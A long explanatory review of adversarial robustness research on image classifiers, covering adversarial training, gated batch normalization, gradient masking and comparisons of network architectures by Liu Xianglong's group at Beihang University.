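# Adversarial defenses and robust generalization: the work of Liu Xianglong's group at Beihang University

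## Adversarial training and the group's first defenses, 2019 to 2021

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to stay correct when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Liu Xianglong's group at Beihang University in Beijing has published work on both attacks and defenses since 2019. Its two main works on defense are gated batch normalization, a network layer meant to resist several kinds of attack at once, and a comparison of 20 network architectures under attacks they were not trained on. Aishan Liu, a former doctoral student of Liu Xianglong and now an associate professor at Beihang, is first author of both. Dacheng Tao, who was at the University of Sydney when the group began this work, co-authored both and many other papers in Aishan Liu's list of *Selected Publications*.

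### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the altered image usually looks the same to a person as the original. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues explain in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) that most networks tolerate a good deal of random noise, yet for almost any correctly classified image, a very small step in some direction changes the predicted label. An attack is an algorithm that looks for such a direction.

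Researchers mostly use three measures, known as lp norms, of how much an attack changes an image. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard collection of 60,000 color photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack changes these numbers. The l1 norm is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs. The l2 norm is their straight-line length, the square root of the sum of their squares. The l-infinity norm is the largest single change, also ignoring sign.

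If an attacker raises the red, green and blue values of one pixel by 0.1 each, the change has an l1 norm of 0.3, an l2 norm of about 0.17 and an l-infinity norm of 0.1. If the attacker instead adds 0.03 to all 3,072 values, the l-infinity norm drops to 0.03, but the l2 norm rises to about 1.7 and the l1 norm to about 92.

The budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make in a given norm. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, used CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 in l1, 0.5 in l2 and 0.03 in l-infinity, which later became common. The one-pixel change above is well within the l1 and l2 budgets but exceeds the l-infinity budget. The change spread over the whole image exactly meets the l-infinity budget but far exceeds the other two. The three norms therefore permit quite different attacks, which causes most of the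 problems described below.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the defense that has held up best. The idea is to attack the model while it learns and to train it on the results. Maini and colleagues write it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

Here f is the network with weights θ, x is a training image, y is its correct label, and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the change δ, within the budget, that makes the loss as large as possible. The trainer then looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss small, which is the outer minimization.

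Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which works in small steps:

1. Start from the unaltered image, or from a random point near it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives for each color value the direction that raises the loss.
3. Take a step. Under the l-infinity norm, every value moves up or down by the same small amount, according to the sign of its gradient.
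4. If the total change now exceeds the budget, project it back to the nearest allowed change. Under l-infinity this only means clipping each value.
5. Repeat from step 2, often for ten steps or more.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single large l-infinity step. The l1 version of PGD is hard to use in practice because the steepest l1 step changes only one color value at a time. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) therefore designed a variant that changes many values per step, which made l1 training practical.

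Once PGD has found a change, the trainer updates the weights as if the altered image were an ordinary training image. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the inner maximum is exact. PGD only approximates that maximum, so the theorem does not strictly apply, and Maini and colleagues instead justify the method by its test results.

### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a given attack. Worst-case accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every attack in a set, so it can never exceed the lowest robust accuracy in that set. Tramèr and Boneh also report the average over attack types, but they consider the worst case the more natural measure for security because a real attacker can choose whichever attack works on each image.

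All of these figures depend on how strong the attacks are. A defense may look robust because its gradients are not useful to PGD, even though adversarial examples still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking, and Tramèr and Boneh traced one case of it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which most pixels are black. Networks trained against l-infinity attacks learned first-layer filters that screen out any pixel below a threshold. An l-infinity attack cannot raise a black pixel above that threshold, and although an l1 or l2 attack can, PGD fails to do so because the gradient below the threshold is zero. Attacks that use no gradients succeeded, and a network trained against all three norms, which had looked robust under PGD, scored only 52% against them.

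Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 in response to such cases. It is a fixed set of strong attacks, including a self-adjusting form of PGD and an attack that uses random search instead of gradients, and it needs no tuning. Because everyone runs the same set, it has become a common test of robustness, and a result obtained with PGD alone is now less convincing than it was in 2019.

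### Two meanings of robust generalization

The phrase "adversarially robust generalization" covers two different things, and papers do not always keep them apart.

One meaning of robust generalization concerns new images. Models tend to do better on their training data than on new data, and the difference is called the generalization gap. This gap can be very wide under attack. When Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on CIFAR-10 against two attack types together, the networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but the better one withstood both types on only 61.1% of test images. Tramèr and Boneh suggested that the networks had found few features that hold up against both types and had memorized the training data instead.

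The other meaning concerns whether robustness gained against one kind of attack carries over to kinds not used in training. More training images may narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, but they won't necessarily help against a different kind of attack. The group's two main works deal mostly with robustness across attack types.

### The problem as it stood in 2020

By 2020 it was clear that robustness did not carry over well from one norm to another. Maini and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 in six ways and attacked each version in all three norms, with ten random restarts per attack on 1,000 test images. The table gives each version's accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent.

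| Training | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| l2 only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| l1 only | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| MAX | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| AVG | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

The network trained against l-infinity attacks correctly classified half its test images under l-infinity attacks but less than a sixth under l1 attacks. Its robustness transferred much better to l2 attacks. The network trained only against l1 attacks did badly even against l1 attacks. It resisted the l1 version of PGD reasonably well, but attacks that use no gradients defeated it.

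Some of this conflict may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh constructed a task with two labels, +1 and −1, in which each input has one strong feature that usually equals the label and many weak features that are each only slightly correlated with it. An attacker with a small l-infinity budget cannot flip the strong feature but can shift all the weak ones enough to reverse their sum. An l1 attacker can flip the strong feature by using its whole budget on it, but does not have enough budget to shift all the weak ones. A classifier that relies on either kind of feature is therefore vulnerable to one of the attackers. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier for this task has an average error over the two attacks below one half, the error from always guessing the same label.

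They also warned that such distributions are much simpler than real data, and their results on photographs were milder. With the l-infinity and l1 budgets they chose, separate networks reached 71.0% and 66.2% robust accuracy, each against its own attack. Without a conflict, a single network could have reached 66.2% in the worst case, but the best one reached 61.1%. The 5.1-point gap is real but far from the complete exclusion in the theorem.

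Researchers had proposed several remedies by then, some of which did not use adversarial training. Maini and colleagues report that Schott and colleagues built a classifier for MNIST out of generative models, and that Croce and Hein devised a defense with provable guarantees that adds a penalty term to the loss. The three remedies in the table, AVG, MAX and MSD, are forms of adversarial training. AVG and MAX, both from Tramèr and Boneh, run a separate attack in each norm on every training image. AVG then trains on all the resulting examples, and MAX only on the one with the highest loss. MSD (multi steepest descent), from Maini and colleagues, builds a single adversarial example. At each step of the attack, it tries one step in every norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most, so the attack can change norm partway, unlike the separate attacks in AVG and MAX.

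MSD had the best worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10, as the table shows, and also on MNIST, where it reached 58.4% against 42.1% for MAX and 34.9% for AVG. MAX beat AVG on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, so a practitioner could not know in advance which to prefer. MAX was also hard to tune. On MNIST, only about one in ten of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried gave it a worst-case accuracy above 40%. All three methods needed several times as much computation as ordinary adversarial training because the attack has to cover every norm.

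Another limit of AVG and MAX is that their users train against the same attacks that they later test, so *MultiRobustBench* (2023) classes them as defenses with full knowledge. The worst-case figures above therefore do not show how well they handle unknown attack types. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020) judged in *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization* that accuracy against each separate attack type was still far from satisfactory.

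### Adversarial noise propagation

The Beihang group's first defenses focused on the hidden layers between a network's input and its prediction. A small change to the input often grows as it passes through these layers, so the group reasoned that training should make the layers themselves less sensitive. One early method, *PDA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2019), instead added adversarial noise of varying strength to the training images, to protect against both attacks and ordinary image damage such as blur. It appeared in a journal in 2021 as progressive diversified augmentation.

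Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) presented adversarial noise propagation in *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*. Ordinary adversarial training disturbs only the image, but this method also disturbs the values inside each chosen hidden layer. Like an attack, the added disturbance is meant to raise the loss.

This would be expensive if each layer needed its own attack. The method avoids the expense with a simple observation. When noise is added to a layer's values, the gradient of the loss with respect to the noise equals the gradient with respect to the values themselves, and training computes that gradient anyway. For each batch of images the procedure runs as follows. The backward pass, which computes gradients in order to update the weights, also leaves a copy of each layer's gradient in a store. The method turns this copy into noise by the rule

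$$r \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,r + \frac{\varepsilon}{k}\cdot\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

where r is the layer's noise, g its gradient, ε the total step size and k the number of rounds per batch. The factor η makes older noise fade. The next forward pass adds the noise to the layer, just before the activation function, and the cycle repeats k times. The network sees only clean images throughout. After training the store is discarded, so the finished model is no larger or slower than before.

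The method's results depend a good deal on the attack. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, its clean accuracy was 91.7%, compared with 83.1% for ordinary PGD training and 92.1% for a network with no defense. Under a PGD attack with full access to the network, its robust accuracy was only 28.9%, compared with 41.4% for PGD training. It did better than PGD training against the Carlini and Wagner attack, by 48.1% to 42.4%, and on images with blur, snow and similar damage. Liu and colleagues concluded that the method had a significant advantage when the attacker knows the network. But a defense should be judged by the strongest attack against it, and their PGD figures for CIFAR-10 do not support this conclusion.

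The more durable result came from combining PGD training with noise in the hidden layers, which reached 44.3% accuracy under PGD, about three points more than PGD training alone. But clean accuracy fell to 82.0%, and high clean accuracy had been the main attraction of the noise method on its own.

### Why shallow layers seemed to matter most

Liu and colleagues then asked whether every layer needs noise, and the answer influenced the group's later work more than the method itself did. In VGG-16, robustness rose as they added noise to each of the first four layers from the input, then stopped improving. When they added noise to only one layer at a time, it helped less in deeper layers.

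A different kind of test supported this. Each layer of the network included batch normalization, a step that rescales the layer's values using a stored mean and variance. Liu and colleagues replaced these stored statistics in a network trained with their method, one layer at a time, with those of an undefended network. Robustness fell most when they replaced the statistics of shallow layers, those near the input, and progressively less for deeper ones. The early layers' statistics therefore held a good part of what the robust network had learned. The group soon built a defense out of batch normalization.

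They also offered a theoretical argument. Noise in the first layer passes through the weights of all later layers, so an upper bound on its effect on the output contains more factors than the bound for noise near the end. But an upper bound does not show that the actual effect is larger, and this one concerns how much the output moves, which is not the same as robustness after training. Liu and colleagues wrote that the reasons for the difference between shallow and deep layers remained unclear. The experiments on layers also used FGSM, the single-step attack, on one type of network. It is fair to treat the finding as a good empirical lead for its time, but not as an established result.

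### Neuron sensitivity

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, looked at single neurons, by which they mean single channels of a convolutional layer. They fed the network pairs of images, each a clean image and its adversarial version, and recorded how much every neuron's output differed between the two. The average difference over N pairs, adjusted for the size of the output, is the neuron's sensitivity:

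$$\sigma(F) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\|F(x_i)-F(x_i')\|_1}{\dim F(x_i)}$$

where F(x) is the neuron's output for the clean image x, and x′ is the attacked image. The tenth of the neurons in each layer with the highest values are the sensitive neurons.

When Zhang and colleagues reduced the outputs of these sensitive neurons by 5%, the network became a little more robust than a comparison network in which they reduced the outputs of other neurons, with similar clean accuracy. When they reduced the outputs by about 30%, the network could hardly classify clean images. The sensitive neurons evidently carry much of the information the network needs for ordinary recognition, so one cannot simply remove them as defects.

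The defense therefore keeps the sensitive neurons and makes their outputs more stable. It adds a penalty to the adversarial training loss, equal to the difference in these neurons' outputs between the clean and the attacked image. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under l-infinity PGD rose from 37.4% for PGD training alone to 39.6%, and clean accuracy rose from 85.1% to 86.0%. The gain is small, but a control experiment supports the explanation by showing that the choice of neurons mattered. Penalizing all neurons gave a robust accuracy of 37.9%, and penalizing a random tenth gave 35.5%, which is worse than no penalty.

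Zhang and colleagues also found that PGD training by itself lowers sensitivity throughout the network, which suggests why it works. To check for gradient masking, they tested with two attacks that estimate gradients from the network's outputs, and the advantage remained. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues reported results under AutoAttack, so the exact margins of both early defenses are uncertain by later standards.

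The two papers got their best results at opposite ends of the network. The sensitivity penalty worked best on layers 8 to 13 of VGG-16, near the output, whereas noise injection worked best on the first four. Both findings can be true, because the two methods act differently. In the measurements of Zhang and colleagues, the disturbance from an attack grows from layer to layer, so a penalty near the end acts where the deviation is largest. Noise injected near the beginning passes through all the later layers and trains them as well. If so, "shallow layers matter most" describes where to inject noise, not where robustness resides in general. In 2020 Liu and colleagues cited the claim without this qualification, as one possible reason why gated batch normalization worked better in the early layers.

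## Gated batch normalization against several perturbation types, 2020 to 2024

By 2020 several researchers suspected that batch normalization (BN) makes adversarial training harder. During training, BN rescales its inputs using their mean and variance over the current batch of images. If a batch mixes clean and attacked images whose means and variances differ, the combined statistics fit neither kind well. Xie and Yuille (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Training at Scale*, therefore put clean and attacked images in separate batches and gave each kind its own set of BN layers. They noted that one could also replace BN with a method such as group normalization, which computes statistics for each image separately.

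Lo and Patel (2020), in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, extended the idea to several attack types. Their defense for video classifiers, MultiBN, replaces every BN layer with three parallel branches, one each for clean videos, attacks bounded by an lp norm, and attacks that someone could carry out physically, such as a sticker placed in the scene. A selection module detects the type of attack and weights the branches accordingly. Lo and Patel assumed that attacks within a group have similar statistics, so they trained on one attack from each group and tested on another. For example, the network trained against l-infinity PGD was also tested on an attack that changes only a few pixels per frame. They reported better robustness than earlier methods against both the attacks used in training and the unseen ones.

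Three months later, the Beihang group presented gated batch normalization (GBN), which applies much the same idea to images, with a separate branch for each norm.

### The multi-domain hypothesis

In *Towards Defending Multiple ℓp-norm Bounded Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020) started from what they called the multi-domain hypothesis. They proposed that l1, l2 and l-infinity perturbations come from different statistical distributions, or domains, and that a network should normalize each separately. The journal version (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) appeared online in 2023 and in print the next year. In its abstract, they instead report observing that the perturbations have different statistical properties and that batch normalization statistics can separate them.

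The preprint includes a proof for a linear classifier, which multiplies each of the d input values by a weight and adds up the results. An l-infinity attacker with budget ε does the most damage by moving every value by ε in the harmful direction. An l1 attacker with the same ε does best to spend all of it on the value with the largest weight. The two attacked images then agree in that one value and differ by ε in each of the others, so the straight-line distance between them is

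$$\|x_{\infty}-x_{1}\|_2=\sqrt{(d-1)\,\varepsilon^2}=\varepsilon\sqrt{d-1}$$

For a CIFAR-10 image and an ε of 0.03, this comes to about 1.7.

The result is correct, but it is weak evidence about deep networks. The proof assumes the same ε for both attacks, whereas the experiments allow 12 in l1 and 0.03 in l-infinity. At equal ε the l1 change is tiny, so nearly all of the distance is the length of the l-infinity change. The proof also computes distances between individual images, but BN uses means and variances over a batch, and two sets of images can be far apart image by image and still have the same mean. This happens even in the linear case. With two classes, the attacker pushes the classes in opposite directions, so in a batch with equal numbers of both, the pushes cancel and the mean does not move. The variance may still change, but the proof does not cover that.

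Liu, Tang and colleagues measured the statistics of the different branches in a deep network and found them almost indistinguishable in the first layer. This fits the group's earlier finding that the disturbance from an attack grows from layer to layer, but fits less well with their finding that GBN works better in the early layers. If separate statistics were the whole reason for GBN's success, it should help most where the statistics differ most.

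### How the layer works

Ordinary BN turns a value z in a given channel into

$$\hat z=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}}+\beta$$

where μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learns. At test time, μ and σ² are running averages that the layer stored during training.

A GBN layer has four such branches, for clean images and for l1, l2 and l-infinity perturbations, and each branch keeps its own mean and variance. The layer also contains a small network, the gate, which takes in the same values as the branches and estimates which type of perturbation the image carries. It outputs four weights that add up to 1. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the four normalized values:

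$$\hat z=\sum_{k=0}^{3} g_k(z)\,\hat z_k$$

where ẑₖ is the result from branch k and gₖ(z) is the weight that the gate gives it.

Training goes roughly as follows:

1. Attack each training image separately in l1, l2 and l-infinity. Together with the clean image, this gives four versions.
2. Send each version through its own branch. The trainer made the attacks, so the type of each version is known.
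3. Compute the classification loss over all four versions.
4. Compute the gate loss, which grows when a gate assigns a version to the wrong perturbation type.
5. Update the network and the gates to reduce these losses.

At test time, the network has no information about whether or how an image was altered. The gates estimate this, and each layer mixes its branches according to the estimate.

In an example with made-up numbers, a channel value of 2.0 reaches the layer, the scale is 1, the shift is 0, and the gate assigns the highest probability to an l-infinity perturbation.

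| Branch | Mean | Standard deviation | Normalized value | Gate weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| l1 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| l2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| l-infinity | 2.0 | 2.00 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.00 |

The output is 0.26. A value of 2.0 is well above average for a clean image but exactly average for an l-infinity example, and the output is closer to what the l-infinity branch alone would give. Now suppose an attacker changes other parts of the image so that the gate gives the clean branch a weight of 0.9 and the others 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The output rises to about 0.95, although the channel value is still 2.0. An attacker can therefore change what the next layer receives by manipulating only the gate, and any test of GBN has to account for this.

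### Results and cost

All the GBN results here come from the 2020 preprint. Its main CIFAR-10 test used ResNet-20, a small network, and the same budgets as Maini and colleagues. GBN reached a worst-case accuracy of 48.7%, compared with 37.9% for MSD, the best earlier method in the tests by Maini and colleagues. GBN's clean accuracy was 80.7%.

A gain of almost eleven points is large for this field. The comparison within the preprint is the right one to use. Maini and colleagues measured 47.0% for MSD, close to GBN's 48.7%, but they used a much larger network, ResNet-18, and a different set of attacks, so comparing the two figures means little.

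Liu, Tang and colleagues also reported large gains over earlier defenses on MNIST and on the harder Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. GBN took 31.1 hours to train, compared with 7.7 for MSD. The extra normalization branches probably account for little of the added time, because BN has few parameters and Lo and Patel found that additional branches add little computation. GBN also has to run three separate attacks on each image and train the gates.

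### Attacks that made the network more accurate

On Tiny-ImageNet, GBN was more accurate under ten of the twelve attacks than on clean images, which is a warning sign. It correctly classified 43.4% of clean test images, but 50.2% of test images perturbed by an l-infinity PGD attack.

Properly measured robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. The perturbation budget is an upper limit, so an attacker can leave an image unchanged, and every image the network already misclassifies counts as a successful attack. True robust accuracy on this data is therefore at most 43.4%, and probably much lower. PGD is supposed to raise the loss, but here it corrected more of the network's mistakes than it caused.

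A poorly trained clean branch may explain part of this, because the gate sends attacked images through another branch, where they might be classified more accurately. The network may also have learned to exploit the attack. PGD uses the correct label to decide how to change the image, so the change may contain information about that label. Under either explanation, 50.2% is not a measure of robustness.

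The CIFAR-10 results have a different problem. An attack that takes many steps should find at least as many adversarial examples as a single-step attack, but two multi-step attacks found fewer. The single-step attack FGSM reduced accuracy to 56.0%, while PGD with 1,000 steps reduced it to 58.1%. MI-FGSM, which takes many steps and uses momentum to carry part of each step into the next, reduced it only to 72.9%.

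*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists this pattern, in which one-step attacks do better than multi-step attacks, as a sign of gradient masking. The multi-step attack has probably become stuck where the gradient no longer leads to a higher loss. Other signs include black-box attacks, which have no access to the network's gradients, doing better than attacks with full access, a much larger budget not helping the attacker, and random guessing finding adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.

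In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on misleading or missing gradients. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. One of the defenses recoded each color value as a series of zeros and ones. Adversarial examples made against a different network damaged it more than direct attacks did, which was a sign that its gradients were unreliable. When Athalye and colleagues replaced the unusable gradient with an approximation, the defense proved weaker than ordinary adversarial training.

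They found gradient masking in defenses with steps that have no usable derivative, with random choices at test time, or with very long chains of computation through which the gradient vanishes or explodes. GBN has none of these obvious causes. If it masks gradients, it must have learned to do so in training, as the MNIST networks of Tramèr and Boneh did when they learned to screen out dark pixels. This could plausibly happen in the gates. When a gate gives one perturbation type nearly all the weight, a small change in the image hardly alters the weights, so the gradient gives an attacker little help in fooling the gate.

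This evidence is circumstantial. Athalye and colleagues warned that their signs may not apply in every case, and a badly chosen step size can also weaken an iterative attack. Poor tuning could explain the MI-FGSM result, but it is a less convincing explanation for PGD, which should have been able to match FGSM in 1,000 steps.

Some of the preprint's AutoAttack results also appear inconsistent. AutoAttack's total counts only the images classified correctly under all of its attacks, so it should never exceed the score under any single attack, but in some results it does. The scores for individual attacks may come from separate runs or different images. Whatever the reason, these results cannot settle the question of masking as AutoAttack normally might.

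### The attacks designed for GBN

Liu, Tang and colleagues knew that GBN might mislead standard attacks, so they also tested it with black-box attacks, attacks through a chosen branch, and attacks on the gates themselves. These tests went further than those in many defense papers of the time. The attack on the gates matters most because it tests the new part of GBN.

That attack worked in two stages, first against the classifier and then against the gates. It left the network 71 to 73% accurate, which is higher than under plain PGD. An attack that uses knowledge of the defense should do at least as well as one that doesn't, so this result is better evidence that the attack was weak than that GBN is robust. The likely weakness is the order of the stages. An attacker needs one altered image that misleads the gates and produces a wrong class at the same time, but nothing in the procedure prevents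 the second stage from undoing the damage done in the first.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, showed how common this sort of failure was. They substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen recently published defenses they tested, almost all of which had already undergone attacks designed for them. Their attacks needed no new techniques and were usually simpler than those in the original papers.

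One of their main recommendations is to attack the whole defense at once if it is differentiable from end to end, and to avoid extra loss terms unless they are necessary. By this standard, the best starting point for an attack on GBN is PGD on the complete network, including the gates, using only the final classification loss. The gates then matter only through their effect on the predicted class. Plain PGD already comes close to this, which may be why it did better than the two-stage attack.

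But PGD depends on useful gradients, and the FGSM result gives reason to doubt them. In such cases, Tramèr and colleagues suggest other ways of raising the same loss, including more restarts and gradient-free searches. For GBN, one could also hold the gate weights fixed, attack each branch in turn, and test the resulting images on the complete network. An image should count as robust only if the network classifies it correctly both unperturbed and after each of these attacks. The preprint includes some of these steps, but its two-stage test does not combine them in a joint attack on the classifier and the gates.

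Gradient masking would also weaken GBN's training. GBN trains on attacks against itself, and if those attacks miss many adversarial examples, the network never learns to resist them. Tramèr and colleagues found that, for this reason, many defenses combined with adversarial training ended up less robust than adversarial training alone. Better attacks probably wouldn't eliminate all of GBN's advantage over MSD, since GBN is itself a form of adversarial training and splitting the statistics is a sensible remedy for a real problem. But 48.7% is best treated as an upper limit on GBN's worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its eleven-point lead as provisional.

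Independent tests could reduce this uncertainty, but no outside re-evaluation of GBN has turned up. The group has released code with instructions for training LeNet-5, a small, old network, with GBN, with AVG or without a defense, and for testing the GBN version under PGD. Researchers can use it to study the gates on a small scale, but LeNet-5 experiments cannot resolve the doubts about the CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet results.

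## Network architecture and robustness to untrained attacks, 2021 to 2023

Gated batch normalization changes only one kind of layer in a network. From 2021 the Beihang group also studied whether a network's architecture, its overall design, affects robustness. Most image classifiers belong to one of two families. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so each layer combines only neighboring values, and only later layers combine information from distant parts of the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and uses attention to give each patch a weighted mix of the values of all patches. The network computes these weights from the image.

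### RobustART

In *RobustART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) compared 49 hand-designed networks from 15 families on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks included convolutional networks, transformers and MLP-Mixers, which connect image patches with fully connected layers instead of attention.

Earlier comparisons of transformers and convolutional networks had contradicted each other. Researchers usually trained transformers on heavily altered copies of the images but did not do the same for convolutional networks, and Tang and colleagues attributed the contradictions to this unequal training. They therefore gave all 49 networks the same image alterations and the same length of training. The transformers still needed a different update rule, because they fail to train with the one that suits most convolutional networks.

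Each network was then tested on nine attacks, each at three budgets, on natural changes such as blur and fog, and on "system noise", the small differences that arise when software decodes or resizes an image differently. The transformers ViT, ViTAE and DeiT did best under attack, while convolutional networks did best on natural changes and system noise. Swin, a transformer that computes attention only within small windows, behaved more like a convolutional network.

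The ranking under attack is fragile because it compares networks that had no adversarial training. ViT-B/16, one of the top-ranked networks, scored 22.3 out of 100 in the worst case at the smallest budgets (0.5/255 in l-infinity), 0.06 at the middle ones and zero at the largest. The order also changed with the budget and the type of attack. DeiT beat the convolutional network ResNeXt at an l-infinity budget of 0.5/255 but lost to it at 2/255. ViT beat ResNet under AutoAttack but lost to it under FGSM.

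In a separate experiment, Tang and colleagues trained a few networks against l-infinity PGD. The transformer ViT-B/16 lost much less clean accuracy (66.6% to 60.1%) than ResNet-50 (76.3% to 57.8%).

They also drew more than 1,200 smaller networks from three "supernets", large networks that contain many possible designs, to vary one feature at a time. Larger input images made these networks less robust to attacks, while larger filters and a deeper final stage made them more robust. Making a network larger usually helped too, except in designs meant for phones and other weak hardware.

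### Twenty architectures trained against one attack

The group's second comparison, *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2023), covered 20 architectures adversarially trained against l-infinity PGD with a budget of 8/255. The group tested each one with PGD in the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms and with the l-infinity version of AutoAttack. None of the networks had been trained against the l1 or l2 attacks.

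Six of the 20 networks are convolutional. The other 14 are transformers, hybrids of attention and convolution, and two networks without attention, MLP-Mixer and PoolFormer, which the group counts with the transformers. The last column below gives sparsity, which the next part explains, and the other columns give accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. The results on other datasets and some of the sparsity values are in the study's supplement, *Appendix* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2023).

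| Network | Clean | l-infinity PGD | l2 PGD | l1 PGD | Worst case | Weight sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 (transformer) | 75.99 | 46.48 | 35.77 | 46.14 | 33.54 | 0.63 |
| CoAtNet (hybrid) | 77.73 | 48.27 | 33.80 | 42.30 | 32.17 | 0.41 |
| ViT (transformer) | 78.76 | 46.02 | 30.86 | 39.27 | 29.24 | 0.65 |
| MLP-Mixer (no attention) | 62.86 | 38.93 | 29.27 | 36.50 | 27.42 | 0.22 |
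| VGG (convolutional) | 84.30 | 50.87 | 26.78 | 31.48 | 25.32 | 0.12 |
| Swin (transformer) | 80.44 | 48.61 | 26.58 | 30.47 | 25.04 | – |
| BoTNet (hybrid) | 80.76 | 51.29 | 25.84 | 27.38 | 23.15 | 0.77 |
| WideResNet (convolutional) | 89.54 | 55.17 | 22.55 | 23.68 | 20.88 | 0.11 |
| CeiT (hybrid) | 71.55 | 36.20 | 15.31 | 16.77 | 14.35 | 0.20 |
| ResNet (convolutional) | 87.92 | 54.18 | 17.52 | 15.90 | 14.32 | 0.15 |
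| CvT (hybrid) | 73.76 | 41.36 | 12.75 | 9.25 | 8.76 | 0.21 |

ResNet was almost eight points more accurate than PVTv2 under the attack that both were trained against. Under the l1 attack it was 30 points less accurate, and its worst-case accuracy was less than half of PVTv2's. Liu and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks tend to overfit the trained attack, meaning that their robustness to it does not carry over to other attacks.

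ViTAE had almost twice the worst-case accuracy of ResNet, though both have about 23 million parameters, so size does not explain the difference. The pattern was weaker but still present under TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes a network for changing its prediction when an attacker alters the image. With TRADES, ResNet reached 21.62% in the worst case and PVTv2 reached 35.63%.

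But the ranking does not divide cleanly between the families. CvT and CeiT, which both use attention, came last and fourth from last. VGG, a plain convolutional design from 2014, finished just ahead of Swin. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images, the order changed considerably: CvT rose from last place to third, VGG came fourth, and ViT fell from third to thirteenth. PVTv2 still led with 52.68%, while ResNet withstood all the attacks on only 0.21% of images. An architecture's rank therefore depends heavily on the dataset and perhaps on the version of the network, since the group used mostly unofficial implementations for CIFAR-10. These results support PVTv2's first place much better than they support a general rule about transformers.

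The test budgets also favor networks that do well in l1 and l2. Liu and colleagues allowed perturbations of up to 40 in l1 and 1.5 in l2, about three times the budgets used to test GBN, so the l1 and l2 attacks largely determine worst-case accuracy. ResNet still classified 45.40% of images correctly under l-infinity AutoAttack, so its low score comes almost entirely from the other two norms. Smaller l1 and l2 budgets would give more weight to the l-infinity attack, against which convolutional networks do best. They might not reverse the ranking, though, because the ResNet-18 that Maini and colleagues trained against l-infinity attacks did badly in l1 even at a budget of 12.

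The l1 and l2 figures were also measured only with PGD. In l-infinity, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of PVTv2 and ResNet by eight or nine points more than PGD did, and Maini and colleagues had found that l1 PGD can greatly overstate robustness. Stronger l1 and l2 attacks would probably lower all the scores, perhaps by different amounts for different architectures.

### Weight sparsity and Rademacher complexity

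Liu and colleagues attribute the transformers' advantage to weight sparsity, which they measure as the share of a network's weights whose absolute value is less than 1% of the largest absolute value. This share is 63% in PVTv2 and 15% in ResNet.

Their theoretical argument uses Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of models can fit random labels. Toss a coin for each of n training images to label it +1 or −1, find the model in the family whose outputs agree best with these labels, and average that agreement over all possible tosses:

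$$R_S(F)=\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_{f\in F}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i f(x_i)\right]$$

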